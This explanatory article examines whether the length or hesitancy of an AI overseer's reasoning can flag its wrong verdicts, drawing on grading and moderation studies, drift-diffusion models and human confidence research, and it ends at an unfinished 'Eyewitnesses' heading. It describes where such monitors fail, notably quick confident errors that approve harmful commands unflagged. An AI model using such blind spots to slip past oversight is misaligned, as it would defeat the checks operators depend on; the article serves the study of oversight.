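# Can the difficulty of reaching a verdict serve as an uncertainty signal for AI oversight?

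## What is the proposal, and how could it be tested?

An automated overseer is an AI system that judges another system's output or proposed action. Its verdict is usually a single word, such as "correct" or "incorrect", "allow" or "block". Many overseers are large language models that write out some reasoning before they answer. One proposal for catching their mistakes is to check this reasoning for signs that the verdict was hard to reach. If the overseer reasons at length, changes course or hedges, the operator treats its verdict as doubtful and escalates the case to a stronger model or a human.

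The evidence is appealing partly because it takes no extra computation, since the model generates the reasoning anyway. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that the length of this reasoning should become a standard baseline for estimating a model's confidence. However, the paper studied models answering questions themselves, not judging someone else's answers as an overseer does.

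Grading answers is a typical job for an overseer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 difficult exam questions, each with a verified reference answer and another model's answer, and asked whether that model's answer was correct. The graders were right 96.5% of the time, averaged over 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting. Content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules, is harder. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) put the error rate at 10 to 20% on 1,500 items that mixed text with other media. Overseers also approve actions. Since August 2026, a classifier has by default vetted commands from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for individual and team subscribers. It replaced permission prompts that users approved 97% of the time,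 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

At an error rate of 3.5%, a million graded answers contain 35,000 wrong verdicts, and nothing in the output marks them. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found language-model judges in 46% of the 2025 conference papers on text generation that it analysed, but only 16% of that year's papers checked such judges against human evaluation. In research, an unnoticed error distorts a published score. When a model screens commands, a wrong "allow" on one that deletes files takes effect before anyone reads it. In moderation, according to Bachar and colleagues, the choice between trusting the model and calling a human recurs billions of times a day, so any rule for making that choice must require little computation.

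### What an observer can measure

A process signal is any measurement of how an overseer reached its verdict, as opposed to the verdict's content. The proposal uses five quantities, the last of which is really a setting.

| Quantity | Definition | What remains when the provider hides the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Number of tokens (word pieces) in the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer | The exact count |
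| Revisions | Points in the trace where the model drops or changes a step or a provisional answer | Whatever a summary happens to keep |
| Hedges | Words that mark doubt, such as "maybe" or "wait" | Whatever a summary happens to keep |
| Time | Seconds between the request and the verdict | The full figure, mixed with network delay and server load |
| Reasoning effort | A setting with which the operator tells the model how much to reason | The setting itself |

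The right-hand column matters because the large commercial providers hide the text. According to their developer guides, *Reasoning models* and *Thinking*, OpenAI and Anthropic don't release a model's raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary, and newer Claude models return an empty field to those who don't. Both companies charge for the hidden tokens and report their number. Google also offers summaries and a token count for its Gemini models. An outside observer can therefore measure trace length but can't see most of the revisions and hedges. Summaries are a poor place to count them, since Anthropic has a different model write its summaries to preserve the key ideas, which rarely include an abandoned line of algebra. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can see the whole trace.

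Even when the model's text is available, a hedge is hard to interpret as evidence of uncertainty. Devic and colleagues found that words like "maybe" and "wait" tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next words, so the text could easily have continued differently. They call these words forking tokens and warn that treating them as admissions of doubt risks attributing human psychology to the model.

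Raw token counts also need careful interpretation because they depend on more than the case being judged. One factor is the effort setting. In a small pilot for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes for missing facts, the same checker produced no reasoning tokens with effort switched off and 1,100 to 1,200 at medium effort. Counts also vary by model. On one legal task in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), Qwen3-thinking averaged 9,596 tokens and reached 79% accuracy, while GPT-5 averaged 3,189 and reached 92%. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude also tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows longer, so an overseer reviewing an agent's two-hundredth action may produce a short trace for reasons unrelated to that action. Counts are therefore comparable only for the same model, at the same effort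 setting, on similar requests.

The effort setting is also a poor guide to error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low with medium effort and found no effect on accuracy. This does not rule out the proposal, which concerns variation among verdicts given at the same setting. It could be tested by checking whether the longer verdicts given at medium effort are more often wrong.

Some overseers produce no reasoning trace, so the question has no answer for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first outputs a single yes-or-no token and reasons only about the commands that this step flags. A command that clears the first step has a trace length of zero, whether or not the approval was right. Bachar and colleagues likewise report results for moderators that answer directly, after finding that step-by-step reasoning inflated the models' confidence.

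An operator can also estimate uncertainty without process signals. One way is to ask the model how sure it is and record its stated confidence. Another is to collect repeated samples, or verdicts from several judges, and measure agreement, the share that give the same verdict. Effort has to be shown to be useful compared with these alternatives, and its advantage is that it requires no extra question or run.

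### What difficulty might indicate

If an overseer uses 5,000 tokens on a case where it usually uses 500, the case may be hard, reasonable people may disagree about it, or this particular verdict may be wrong. These three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

A case is hard when judging it takes a lot of work or some of the evidence is missing. Checking a forty-step proof takes a long reasoning trace even if the checker makes no mistakes and no competent reader would dispute the result. Disagreement has a different source, usually the standard for judging the case rather than the facts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Agreement between raters was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. More reasoning would not settle a toxicity rating on which informed people differ, and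 it is unclear what would count as a wrong verdict until someone decides whose standard applies.

Bachar and colleagues built this distinction into their moderation system. Besides "yes" and "no", the model can report that the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because a video frame is ambiguous, or that the policy's definition is unclear. They send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and revise the guidelines when the policy is unclear. Neither kind of report means that the model's verdict was wrong.

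The proposal works only if effort indicates error. Difficulty and disagreement help only to the extent that wrong verdicts are concentrated in hard or disputed cases, and how concentrated they are needs to be measured. A grader may also make confident errors, which are wrong verdicts reached with no sign of difficulty. For example, it may accept a plausible but false answer after a hundred tokens without hesitating. No threshold on effort will catch these errors.

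### How to score a signal

To test the proposal, a researcher collects verdicts, finds out which were wrong, and checks whether the signal was higher for those. The usual score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of wrong verdicts caught against the share of right verdicts flagged by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that the signal ranks a random wrong verdict as more doubtful than a random right one (Ilia and Aziz, 2026, *A Tale of Two Error Categories*). A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means the signal tends to be higher for right verdicts.

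Suppose there are five verdicts, two wrong ones that took 900 and 400 tokens and three right ones that took 300, 500 and 200. That makes six wrong-right pairs. The 900-token error is longer than all three right verdicts, so three pairs are in the correct order. The 400-token error is longer than the right verdicts at 300 and 200 tokens but shorter than the one at 500, which adds two more. Five pairs out of six gives an AUROC of 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

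AUROC depends only on the order of the token counts, so multiplying every count by ten would leave it unchanged. This suits token counts, which are not probabilities. Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely the stated probabilities of being right match the share of verdicts that are right. An overseer that attaches 70% to a thousand verdicts is well calibrated if 700 of them are right. Devic and colleagues use the same figure to show why calibration is not enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help find the errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. Token counts can be calibrated only after someone has used checked verdicts to work out what error rate goes with each length.

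Coverage is the share of cases in which the operator accepts the overseer's own verdict. For the five verdicts above, accepting all of them gives 100% coverage and a 40% error rate. If the operator escalates anything over 600 tokens, coverage falls to 80% and one of the four accepted verdicts is wrong. Lowering the limit to 350 tokens escalates both wrong verdicts, but it also escalates a correct one and reduces coverage to 40%.

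A signal with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are. For example, a threshold might flag 60% of wrong verdicts and 15% of right ones. Applied to 1,000 verdicts from a 96.5% accurate grader, it would flag 21 of the 35 errors and about 145 correct verdicts, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. Rare errors also make the AUROC estimate unreliable. The best design in the Vaugrante and Hagendorff study was 98.3% accurate, or about ten errors in 600 answers. Moving one of those ten from the longest trace to the shortest would change the AUROC by 0.1.

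Testing the signal also requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. In 61 of them (91%), an automated judge decided which answers counted as correct, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against people. To measure the effect, they obtained human labels for four models' answers to 300 questions and rescored seven uncertainty signals. Under poor automated judges, the signal that ranked first by the human labels often dropped to between fourth and sixth place.

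The grading study has a milder version of the problem, which its authors acknowledge. They treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed, and this settled 553 of the 600 items. A mistake that nearly all the graders shared would therefore count as a correct verdict. The test would then overlook errors that every model makes easily, which are the kind an effort signal would be expected to miss.

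### Different cases, or several attempts at one case

An AUROC also depends on which verdicts are paired. In a between-case comparison, researchers take one verdict on each of many cases and check whether the wrong ones came with longer traces. In a within-case comparison, they run the same overseer several times on a single case and check whether the wrong attempts were longer. The attempts differ in length, and sometimes in verdict, because language models usually choose each token partly at random.

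Comparing attempts across cases can give quite different results from comparing them within a case. Suppose an overseer makes ten attempts at an easy case, each 200 tokens long, and gets one wrong, then makes ten attempts at a hard case, each 1,000 tokens long, and gets five wrong. Across all twenty attempts, the AUROC for trace length is 0.74, which looks like a useful signal. Within either case it is exactly 0.5, because right and wrong attempts have the same length. Trace length therefore separates the hard case from the easy one but doesn't help an observer tell which verdicts on the hard case are wrong.

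A signal that works only between cases may be good enough for deciding which cases deserve a second reviewer. An operator who sees one verdict per case benefits from knowing which cases are risky, whatever the reason. But such a signal measures only how difficult a case is, so it has to compete with measures that are easier to obtain, such as the question's topic or other models' failure rate on similar questions. An operator also can't use it to decide which of two conflicting verdicts on the same case to believe.

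The opposite can also happen. Checking a long contract takes more tokens than checking a one-line sum, even when the check goes smoothly, and this variation in length can hide a real difference in token count between right and wrong attempts at each task. A single token limit for all cases would then mostly flag long documents.

Within-case tests need at least one right and one wrong attempt at the same case. They therefore leave out any case that an overseer gets wrong every time, so even a strong within-case result doesn't show whether difficulty signals the mistakes that an overseer makes consistently.

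## Why would a slow decision be more likely to be wrong?

The drift-diffusion model, a mathematical description of a choice between two options, is the standard psychological account of how decision time relates to error. In its simplest version, the time a decision takes does not indicate whether it is right. Slow decisions are more likely to be wrong only under further assumptions. Some of these link slowness to error only across different cases, while others also do so across repeated decisions on the same case. A few instead make quick decisions more likely to be wrong.

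### Evidence that adds up to a bound

Suppose a viewer watches dots on a screen. Some move together while the rest jump about at random, and the viewer has to say whether the group is moving left or right. Each glimpse provides a little evidence, and some glimpses mislead. In the model, the viewer keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for one answer and falls with evidence for the other. When the total reaches an upper or lower bound, the viewer stops and gives the matching answer.

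Let the upper bound stand for the right answer. The drift, v, is the average rate at which the total moves towards it, so clear motion means a high drift. The noise, s, is the size of the random fluctuations around that average. The bounds lie at +a and −a, where a is the amount of net evidence the viewer requires. Over a short time dt, the total x changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the resulting accuracy and average time:

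accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Wider bounds make decisions slower but more accurate, because the fluctuations have more time to cancel out. If the bounds stay fixed, higher drift makes decisions both faster and more accurate. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) ran the dots task with fifteen students. As the share of dots moving together rose from 5% to 50%, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds.

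The stopping rule comes from a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, which collects observations one at a time and stops once they favour one hypothesis strongly enough. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of that test, and Bogacz and colleagues explain that no other rule with the same error rate decides faster on average.

When the drift and the bounds are fixed, slow decisions are no more likely to be wrong than fast ones. Every path that reaches the correct bound after, say, three seconds has a mirror image that reaches the wrong bound at the same time. The drift makes the first path exp(2va/s²) times as likely as the second, and that ratio doesn't depend on time. With v, a and s all equal to 1, there are 7.4 correct decisions for each wrong one, or 88% accuracy, whether they took half a second or ten seconds. Decision time therefore has an AUROC of exactly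 0.5 as a signal of error.

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) attribute this to two effects that cancel out. A slow decision draws on more evidence, which favours accuracy. But it also means the evidence was weak or contradictory, since strong evidence would have reached a bound sooner.

### Mixing easy and hard cases

Real errors rarely take the same time as right answers, and early users of the model considered it defective because it didn't account for this. According to *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026), Roger Ratcliff solved the problem in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Some cases then provide strong evidence and others weak, while the bounds stay fixed.

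Take a = s = 1 and equal numbers of easy cases, with v = 1.5, and hard cases, with v = 0.25. The formula gives 95% accuracy on the easy cases and 62% on the hard ones. The chance of finishing at time t is proportional to cosh(va/s²) · exp(−v²t/2s²), multiplied by a factor that is the same for both kinds. Dividing the easy figure by the hard one gives the odds that a verdict reached at time t came from an easy case:

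odds of easy to hard = 2.28 · exp(−1.094t)

| Time of verdict | Easy cases per hard case | Share of easy cases | Share of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 63% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 43% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 8% | 65% |

Overall accuracy falls steadily as decisions take longer, because easy cases finish early and late verdicts come mostly from hard ones. Within each kind of case, accuracy doesn't change with time, staying at 95% for easy cases and 62% for hard ones. A slow decision is therefore more likely to be wrong only because the case is more likely to be hard.

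Decision time is also a rather poor guide to whether a case is easy or hard. Over all the verdicts in this example, time has an AUROC of about 0.58 for picking out the wrong ones, while a label marking each case as easy or hard would score 0.75. Time scores lower because chance alone makes many easy cases slow and many hard ones quick.

Accuracy can also fall with decision time when there are more than two kinds of case. Fudenberg and colleagues prove this for fixed bounds when drifts are normally distributed around zero. With such drifts, accuracy falls even if the bounds rise over time, provided they rise slowly enough.

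The same sorting can mislead researchers who study reasoning models. They often plot accuracy against length by averaging over the traces still running at each length. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that this average can fall even when no trace's answer gets worse. A downward curve is therefore weak evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes.

### Bounds that fall with time

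A fixed bound is best for someone who knows how strong the evidence will be but not which option it will favour. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out the best rule for someone who doesn't know the strength either and loses a fixed amount for each unit of time spent deciding. Suppose the running total of evidence is still near zero after a long wait. A chooser who is certain that one option is better by a known amount will treat the evidence so far as noise and carry on. Someone without that certainty will conclude that the options are probably about equally good, so further study would gain little. It is therefore best to demand less evidence as time passes, and the optimal bound eventually falls towards zero in proportion to 1/t.

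A falling bound can make decision time a signal of error across attempts at a single case. The earlier formula gives the accuracy of a decision made at time t if a is replaced by the height of the bound at t. If v and s are 1 and the bound drops from 1 to 0.5, accuracy drops from 88% to 73%, even though the case and the quality of its evidence have not changed. If an overseer worked like this, its longer attempts at the same case would be wrong more often.

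Rational stopping doesn't by itself imply that late decisions are more likely to be wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues prove the decline in accuracy only for an average over many decisions, because the optimal bound need not fall at every moment. They also show that if the cost of time can vary freely, almost any shape of bound is optimal under some pattern of costs.

Close decisions also have low stakes in their main model. Someone who picks the worse of two nearly equal lunches loses almost nothing, which is partly why it makes sense to stop. But a wrong "allow" on a command that deletes files does the same damage however close the call seemed. An older result they cite, by J. A. Bather in 1962, fits an overseer better because it assumes that the value of a right answer is known and only the strength of the evidence is uncertain. The bounds still fall to zero in that case, but more slowly,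 in proportion to 1/√t.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' laboratory data, the near-optimal falling bound described more of the subjects than either a fixed bound or an exponentially falling one. Outside the laboratory, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports patterns in board-game moves that fit a model in which players are unsure how good their options are. Krajbich still lists falling bounds as an open dispute in the field.

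This reasoning applies to one decision-maker working on one class of problem. Across people, the pattern can reverse. On reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, people who respond quickly are less likely to be right. Fudenberg and colleagues explain this by supposing that impulsive people find thinking more burdensome and so require less evidence before deciding. An operator who pooled verdicts from a hasty overseer and a careful one could find the slow verdicts more accurate.

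### Errors that come quickly

The running total can start closer to one verdict than the other. Suppose an overseer reviews commands and its total starts halfway towards "allow", with v, a and s again equal to 1. It wrongly allows 36% of harmful commands, compared with 12% from a neutral start. These wrong approvals take 0.42 time units on average, whereas correct blocks take 0.99. With harmless commands, correct approvals take 0.42 and mistaken blocks take 0.99. A time limit would therefore mostly flag blocks and miss the wrong approvals of harmful commands.

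An initial lean is reasonable when one answer is far more common, as with the Claude Code permission prompts, nearly all of which users approved. Ratcliff and McKoon describe two ways the model can represent how people adjust to such an imbalance, either as a shift in the starting point or as a shift in how they read the evidence.

Random variation in the starting point from trial to trial makes errors faster than correct decisions, even if the starting point doesn't favor either answer on average. Most errors then come from trials that began near the wrong bound, and those trials are short. Variation in drift has the opposite effect, so whether errors are faster or slower than correct decisions depends on which kind of variation is larger.

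Time pressure can make errors faster than right answers, because people who hurry set their bounds closer together and the same variation in starting point covers more of the distance between them. In one of Ratcliff and McKoon's illustrations, the starting point ranges over 0.07 units. The bounds are 0.16 apart in the careful condition, where errors are slow, and 0.08 apart in the hurried one, where errors are fast. They report that errors are typically slower than right answers when people are told to be accurate or the task is hard, and usually faster when people are told to be quick or get most answers right. If the same held for AI overseers, the errors of a grader that is right 96.5% of the time would tend to be quick.

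The effect is different when someone else sets the deadline, because the decision-maker no longer chooses when to stop. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's paper, cites experiments in which slower choices were worse under normal conditions but better when subjects had an incentive to be fast. It suggests that people under pressure may stop more or less at random. If so, a later choice is based on more evidence.

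In the mixture of easy and hard cases, suppose the bounds are removed and the decision-maker must answer at a set time, according to whether the total is above or below zero. Accuracy then rises with time, from 66% at t = 0.25 to 77% at t = 1 and 83% at t = 3. When the decision-maker chose when to answer, accuracy fell, and the corresponding figures were 83%, 77% and 65%. Because the same cases and evidence can produce opposite trends, finding that an overseer gives better verdicts with a larger token budget doesn't show that its longer traces are more reliable.

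Quick errors can also come from giving up. The fixed bounds in the worked example suit someone who can't tell an easy case from a hard one in advance. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, studies a decision-maker who can tell, and who sets the bounds for each problem accordingly. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each unit of time costs 0.1. With s = 1, the best bounds give these results:

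| Drift | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (easy) | 97% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 (hard) | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.1 (nearly hopeless) | 51% | 0.06 |

Decision time rises with difficulty and then falls sharply, because in a nearly hopeless case the evidence comes too slowly to be worth waiting for. A very quick decision may therefore be either an easy success or little better than a guess. Gonçalves proposes measuring difficulty instead by adding a small reward for one of the answers and seeing how often choices change. They change more often in hard problems, where the decision-maker has less reason to prefer either answer.

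### Persistence as a sign of progress

In the drift-diffusion model, every moment of thought is equally informative on average, but in many tasks this isn't true. Someone looking for a flaw in a proof may read for an hour without finding anything, then find the flaw in a minute. In such work, the decision to continue depends on whether the search seems to be making progress.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, sets out this rival account using an older idea from research on limited computation. Another step is worthwhile when it is expected to raise the value of stopping with the best available answer by enough to outweigh the effort. Difficulty has no fixed effect under this rule, because a hard problem justifies more work if there is a promising lead and stopping if there isn't.

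Slow decisions can be more likely to be right when solvers persist only with approaches that look promising. In ten attempts at the same puzzle, for example, a solver might see a promising approach in five, work for ten minutes on each and succeed in three. In the other five, the solver sees no promising approach, guesses after two minutes and is right once. The long attempts are then right 60% of the time and the short ones 20%, so an operator who escalated the long attempts would be checking the ones more likely to be right. Wang reports that successful attempts took longer than failed ones among people who tried the same visual puzzles, but found the reverse in a pooled analysis of language models.

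The accounts disagree most clearly about repeated attempts at one case, which makes the within-case comparison the most informative test.

| Assumption | Different cases, same overseer | Repeated attempts at one case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds, equal difficulty | Length unrelated to error | Length unrelated to error |
| Fixed bounds, mixed difficulty | Longer verdicts more often wrong | Length unrelated to error |
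| Falling bounds | Longer verdicts more often wrong | Longer verdicts more often wrong |
| Initial lean towards one verdict | Errors in that direction are short | Errors in that direction are short |
| Overseer can tell difficulty in advance | Hardest cases are short and often wrong | Length unrelated to error |
| Work continues while progress looks likely | Could go either way | Longer verdicts more often right |

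A higher error rate on cases that take longer to decide doesn't identify the mechanism, since both mixed difficulty and falling bounds predict it. If longer attempts at the same case are also wrong more often, mixed difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a language model may fit neither account

Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for quick judgements. Ratcliff and McKoon say that it should be applied only to single-stage decisions with average times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of where it shouldn't be used. Ratcliff and Rouder had earlier suggested, in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (1998), that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts, because the first sometimes fails to produce a decision.

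A reasoning trace also lacks the fresh evidence that the model assumes. An overseer usually has the whole case in its prompt from the start, and each token it generates depends on the ones before. Random errors in independent glimpses of the evidence tend to cancel out, but if the overseer misreads a line early on, later tokens may build on the misreading and the mistake can persist to the end.

A trace may also continue after the model has settled on an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at intermediate points and forced the model to answer. The models generated an average of 760 more tokens per question after their answer last changed. Trace length therefore combines the time taken to reach an answer with whatever the model writes afterwards. Models of human decisions also allow for time spent on other things,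 such as pressing a key, but Ratcliff and McKoon estimate that the spread of this extra time is typically less than a quarter of the spread in decision time. The length of the text after a model's last change of answer need not have a similarly small spread.

Some traces continue after the right answer has appeared. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two problems from a 2025 mathematics competition on which a model found the correct solution, left it to try other approaches, and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. A stopping rule based on either accumulated evidence or expected progress should have ended the trace at the solution. Models may continue past the solution partly because of how software selects their tokens. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that reasoning models contain usable information about when to stop, which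 the usual sampling methods obscure.

Finally, a person gives up time and effort for each further minute of thought, whereas a language model stops when it generates a token that ends the reasoning. Training determines how likely that token is at each point. Wang notes that if training rewards features of long responses for their own sake, a model may keep generating text after the expected gain in accuracy has become small.

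## Do people treat effort as a sign of doubt, and are they right?

People are less confident in answers that took them longer, and on ordinary questions they are right to be, because slow answers are more often wrong. The habit misleads them on questions where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on general knowledge, puzzles and eyewitness memory, where researchers know the right answer and can compare each person's accuracy with their response time and stated confidence.

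### How people judge their own answers

Early theories held that people can sense directly whether a memory is present and how strong it is. Most researchers now favour the cue-utilisation view, which holds that people have no such access and infer their accuracy from cues. A leading cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, and researchers usually measure it by response time. For any such cue, researchers need to check whether people rely on it and whether it is valid, meaning that it correlates with accuracy.

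Koriat and Ackerman (2010), in *Choice latency as a cue for children's subjective confidence*, tested both questions with sixty Israeli schoolchildren. Each child answered 40 general-knowledge questions with two options. A computer timed how long the child took from the appearance of the options to the final click, and the child then rated confidence by sliding a pointer along a scale from cold to hot. The correlations compare each child's answers only with that child's other answers, so they don't depend on some children being slower or more confident than others.

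| Grade (mean age) | Mean time | Correct | Time and confidence | Time and accuracy | Confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (7.9) | 10.1 s | 74% | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| 3rd (9.0) | 7.9 s | 79% | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0.58 |
| 5th (11.1) | 4.5 s | 85% | −0.54 | −0.65 | 0.74 |

The last three columns give gamma, a correlation that depends only on order. Leaving out ties, it is the share of pairs that the two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. If ties are rare, the AUROC for using slow answers to detect errors is (1 − gamma)/2, where gamma is the correlation between time and accuracy. That gives 0.62 for the youngest children and about 0.83 for the oldest.

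The older children relied more on time, and time was also a better guide for them. When Koriat and Ackerman controlled for time, the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 in the fifth grade and only from 0.32 to 0.29 in the second, so most of the children's knowledge of their own accuracy came from cues other than time.

A second experiment resembles the escalation proposal. Twenty second-graders won a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, but they could withhold any answer. Fourteen withheld at least one. These children were right on 77% of the answers they submitted and 59% of those they withheld, compared with 71% overall. In a third experiment, nobody asked the children about confidence, and they still tended to withhold the answers that had taken them longest.

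### Agreement among considerations

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) offers a possible explanation for why speed goes with confidence. It proposes that someone choosing between two answers calls to mind a small sample of considerations, perhaps seven, such as facts, associations or hunches, each favouring one answer. The person picks the answer with more support, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. People take this feeling as the chance that they are right, but in the model it estimates how likely they would be to choose the same answer again with a fresh sample.

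Suppose that 70% of the considerations a person might recall about a question favour answer A, and that on each attempt the person recalls seven at random and chooses the answer that most of them favour. The person will choose A in 87% of attempts, with an average of 5.2 considerations supporting it. In the other 13%, the sample favours B, but usually narrowly, with an average of 4.3 in support. The person is therefore less confident when giving the rarer answer.

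To account for response time, Koriat supposes that the person stops as soon as three considerations in a row favour the same answer, or after a fixed maximum number. If the maximum is seven and 70% of considerations favour A, choosing A takes 4.7 considerations on average and choosing B takes 5.5. Speed is then an easy cue to how much the considerations agree, because nobody has to remember or count them. Koriat cautions that researchers can use speed in this way even if the people they study don't. People may feel the conflict between considerations directly, and the time they take may only reflect that conflict.

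When someone attempts the same question repeatedly, the simplest drift-diffusion model predicts no difference in time between right and wrong answers. Koriat reports four studies in which people judged the same items on social beliefs, attitudes and visual comparisons five to seven times. In all four, people took longer when they gave the answer they chose less often for that item. A slow answer was therefore likely to be unusual for that person, but an unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong.

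People are also more confident on questions that bring a lot to mind, whichever answer they choose, and response time doesn't reflect this. When Koriat divided questions by how familiar people found them, people were more confident on the familiar ones but took about five seconds to answer either kind.

### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat's theory grew out of an odd result from 1975. People guessed which of two foreign words, such as *chou* and *mei*, meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". Some of them had never heard of the languages the words came from. They were right 58% of the time. More surprisingly, they were right more often when they felt more confident, on 66% of the guesses they felt fairly sure about and 54% of those they called wild. They had no knowledge to check their guesses against, so their confidence had to be based on something other than accuracy.

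In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) tested whether people are more confident when they choose the answer most people give, which is usually also the right one. Forty-one students answered 105 two-option general-knowledge questions, many chosen because they tend to mislead people. Koriat sorted the questions by whether a clear majority had picked the right answer, the wrong answer or neither. The table's last column converts the correlation between time and accuracy into an AUROC.

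| Questions | Number | Confidence and accuracy | Time and accuracy | AUROC of a slow answer as a sign of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 35 | 0.47 | −0.26 | 0.63 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Majority wrong | 13 | −0.24 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All | 105 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

On the questions that fooled most people, the students were right 23% of the time, yet their average confidence was 69%. They answered faster and more confidently when they were wrong than when they were right. Confidence fell with time on all three kinds of question, so the students took slowness as a sign of doubt even on the questions where slower answers were more often right. Koriat calls the link between confidence and the common answer the consensuality principle.

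The overall AUROC of 0.52 is low partly because Koriat deliberately included so many deceptive questions, but a smaller number can also lower it. In the earlier example, if 70% of considerations favour the right answer on every question, the number of considerations used predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.63. If one question in ten is misleading, with 70% of considerations favouring the wrong answer, those questions produce 41% of all errors and the AUROC falls to 0.57. A rule that escalated every answer that used all seven considerations would catch 46% of the errors on ordinary questions, but only 26% of those on misleading ones.

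The same reversal occurs within one person. In Koriat's visual tasks, people judged each item five times. Their wrong answers were slower on items they usually got right, but their right answers were slower on items they usually got wrong. If AI overseers behaved this way, an operator who reran an overseer on one case and discarded the slow verdicts would discard the correct ones whenever the overseer's usual verdict was wrong.

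### Trusting speed when it is uninformative

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Sixty-nine engineering students in Israel worked on twelve problems that have a similarly tempting wrong answer. Some typed their own answers and others chose from four options.

Among the students who typed their answers, quick and slow answers were equally likely to be right. Careful thought can help someone avoid the tempting wrong answer, which offsets the usual tendency for slow answers to be worse. But these students' confidence still fell by 0.19 percentage points for every extra second. Among the students who chose from a list of options, slow answers were more often wrong, and confidence fell by 0.25 points a second. The two rates didn't differ significantly, so the students gave speed about as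 much weight when it didn't predict accuracy as when it did.

A second experiment used word puzzles with no such trap. The solver has to find a word that combines with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". Slow answers from the 28 students were wrong much more often, and confidence fell by 0.8 points for each extra second an answer took. Some of that fall reflects the errors among the slow answers. But confidence still fell by 0.51 points a second among right answers alone, where time can't be a clue to accuracy, and by 0.41 among wrong answers alone.

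The students' confidence was nevertheless a good guide to their accuracy on the word puzzles. Even when they answered at similar speeds, they were surer of right answers than of wrong ones, so they must have had better cues than time. For example, a person who finds "apple" can check it against all three words.

Response time is also an imperfect measure of fluency because it includes non-decision time, the drift-diffusion model's term for time spent on things like reading a word or pressing a key. In tests of memory for words, people are more confident when they retrieve the memory faster, but also when non-decision time is shorter. Words that are hard to read on the screen lengthen non-decision time and affect confidence. This makes confidence less accurate, because legibility is no evidence of whether the person has seen the word before.

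Confidence can also vary independently of response time. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews experiments that raise or lower people's confidence without a matching change in accuracy. If people based their confidence mainly on time, they should respond faster in these experiments when they are more confident. This sometimes happens. When researchers made the motion of a cloud of dots more erratic, people became quicker and more confident but no more accurate. In another experiment with moving dots, however, response times followed accuracy instead of confidence. And when Rahnev mixed two kinds of trial, people were much more confident on one kind even though accuracy and response time were the same on both.

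In other experiments, participants falsely told that they are doing worse than others become less confident on later trials but no less accurate. Rahnev concludes that the evidence doesn't fit any simple account of how response time behaves when confidence and accuracy diverge. Even with people, then, measuring response time is a poor substitute for asking them how sure they are.

### Eyewitnesses

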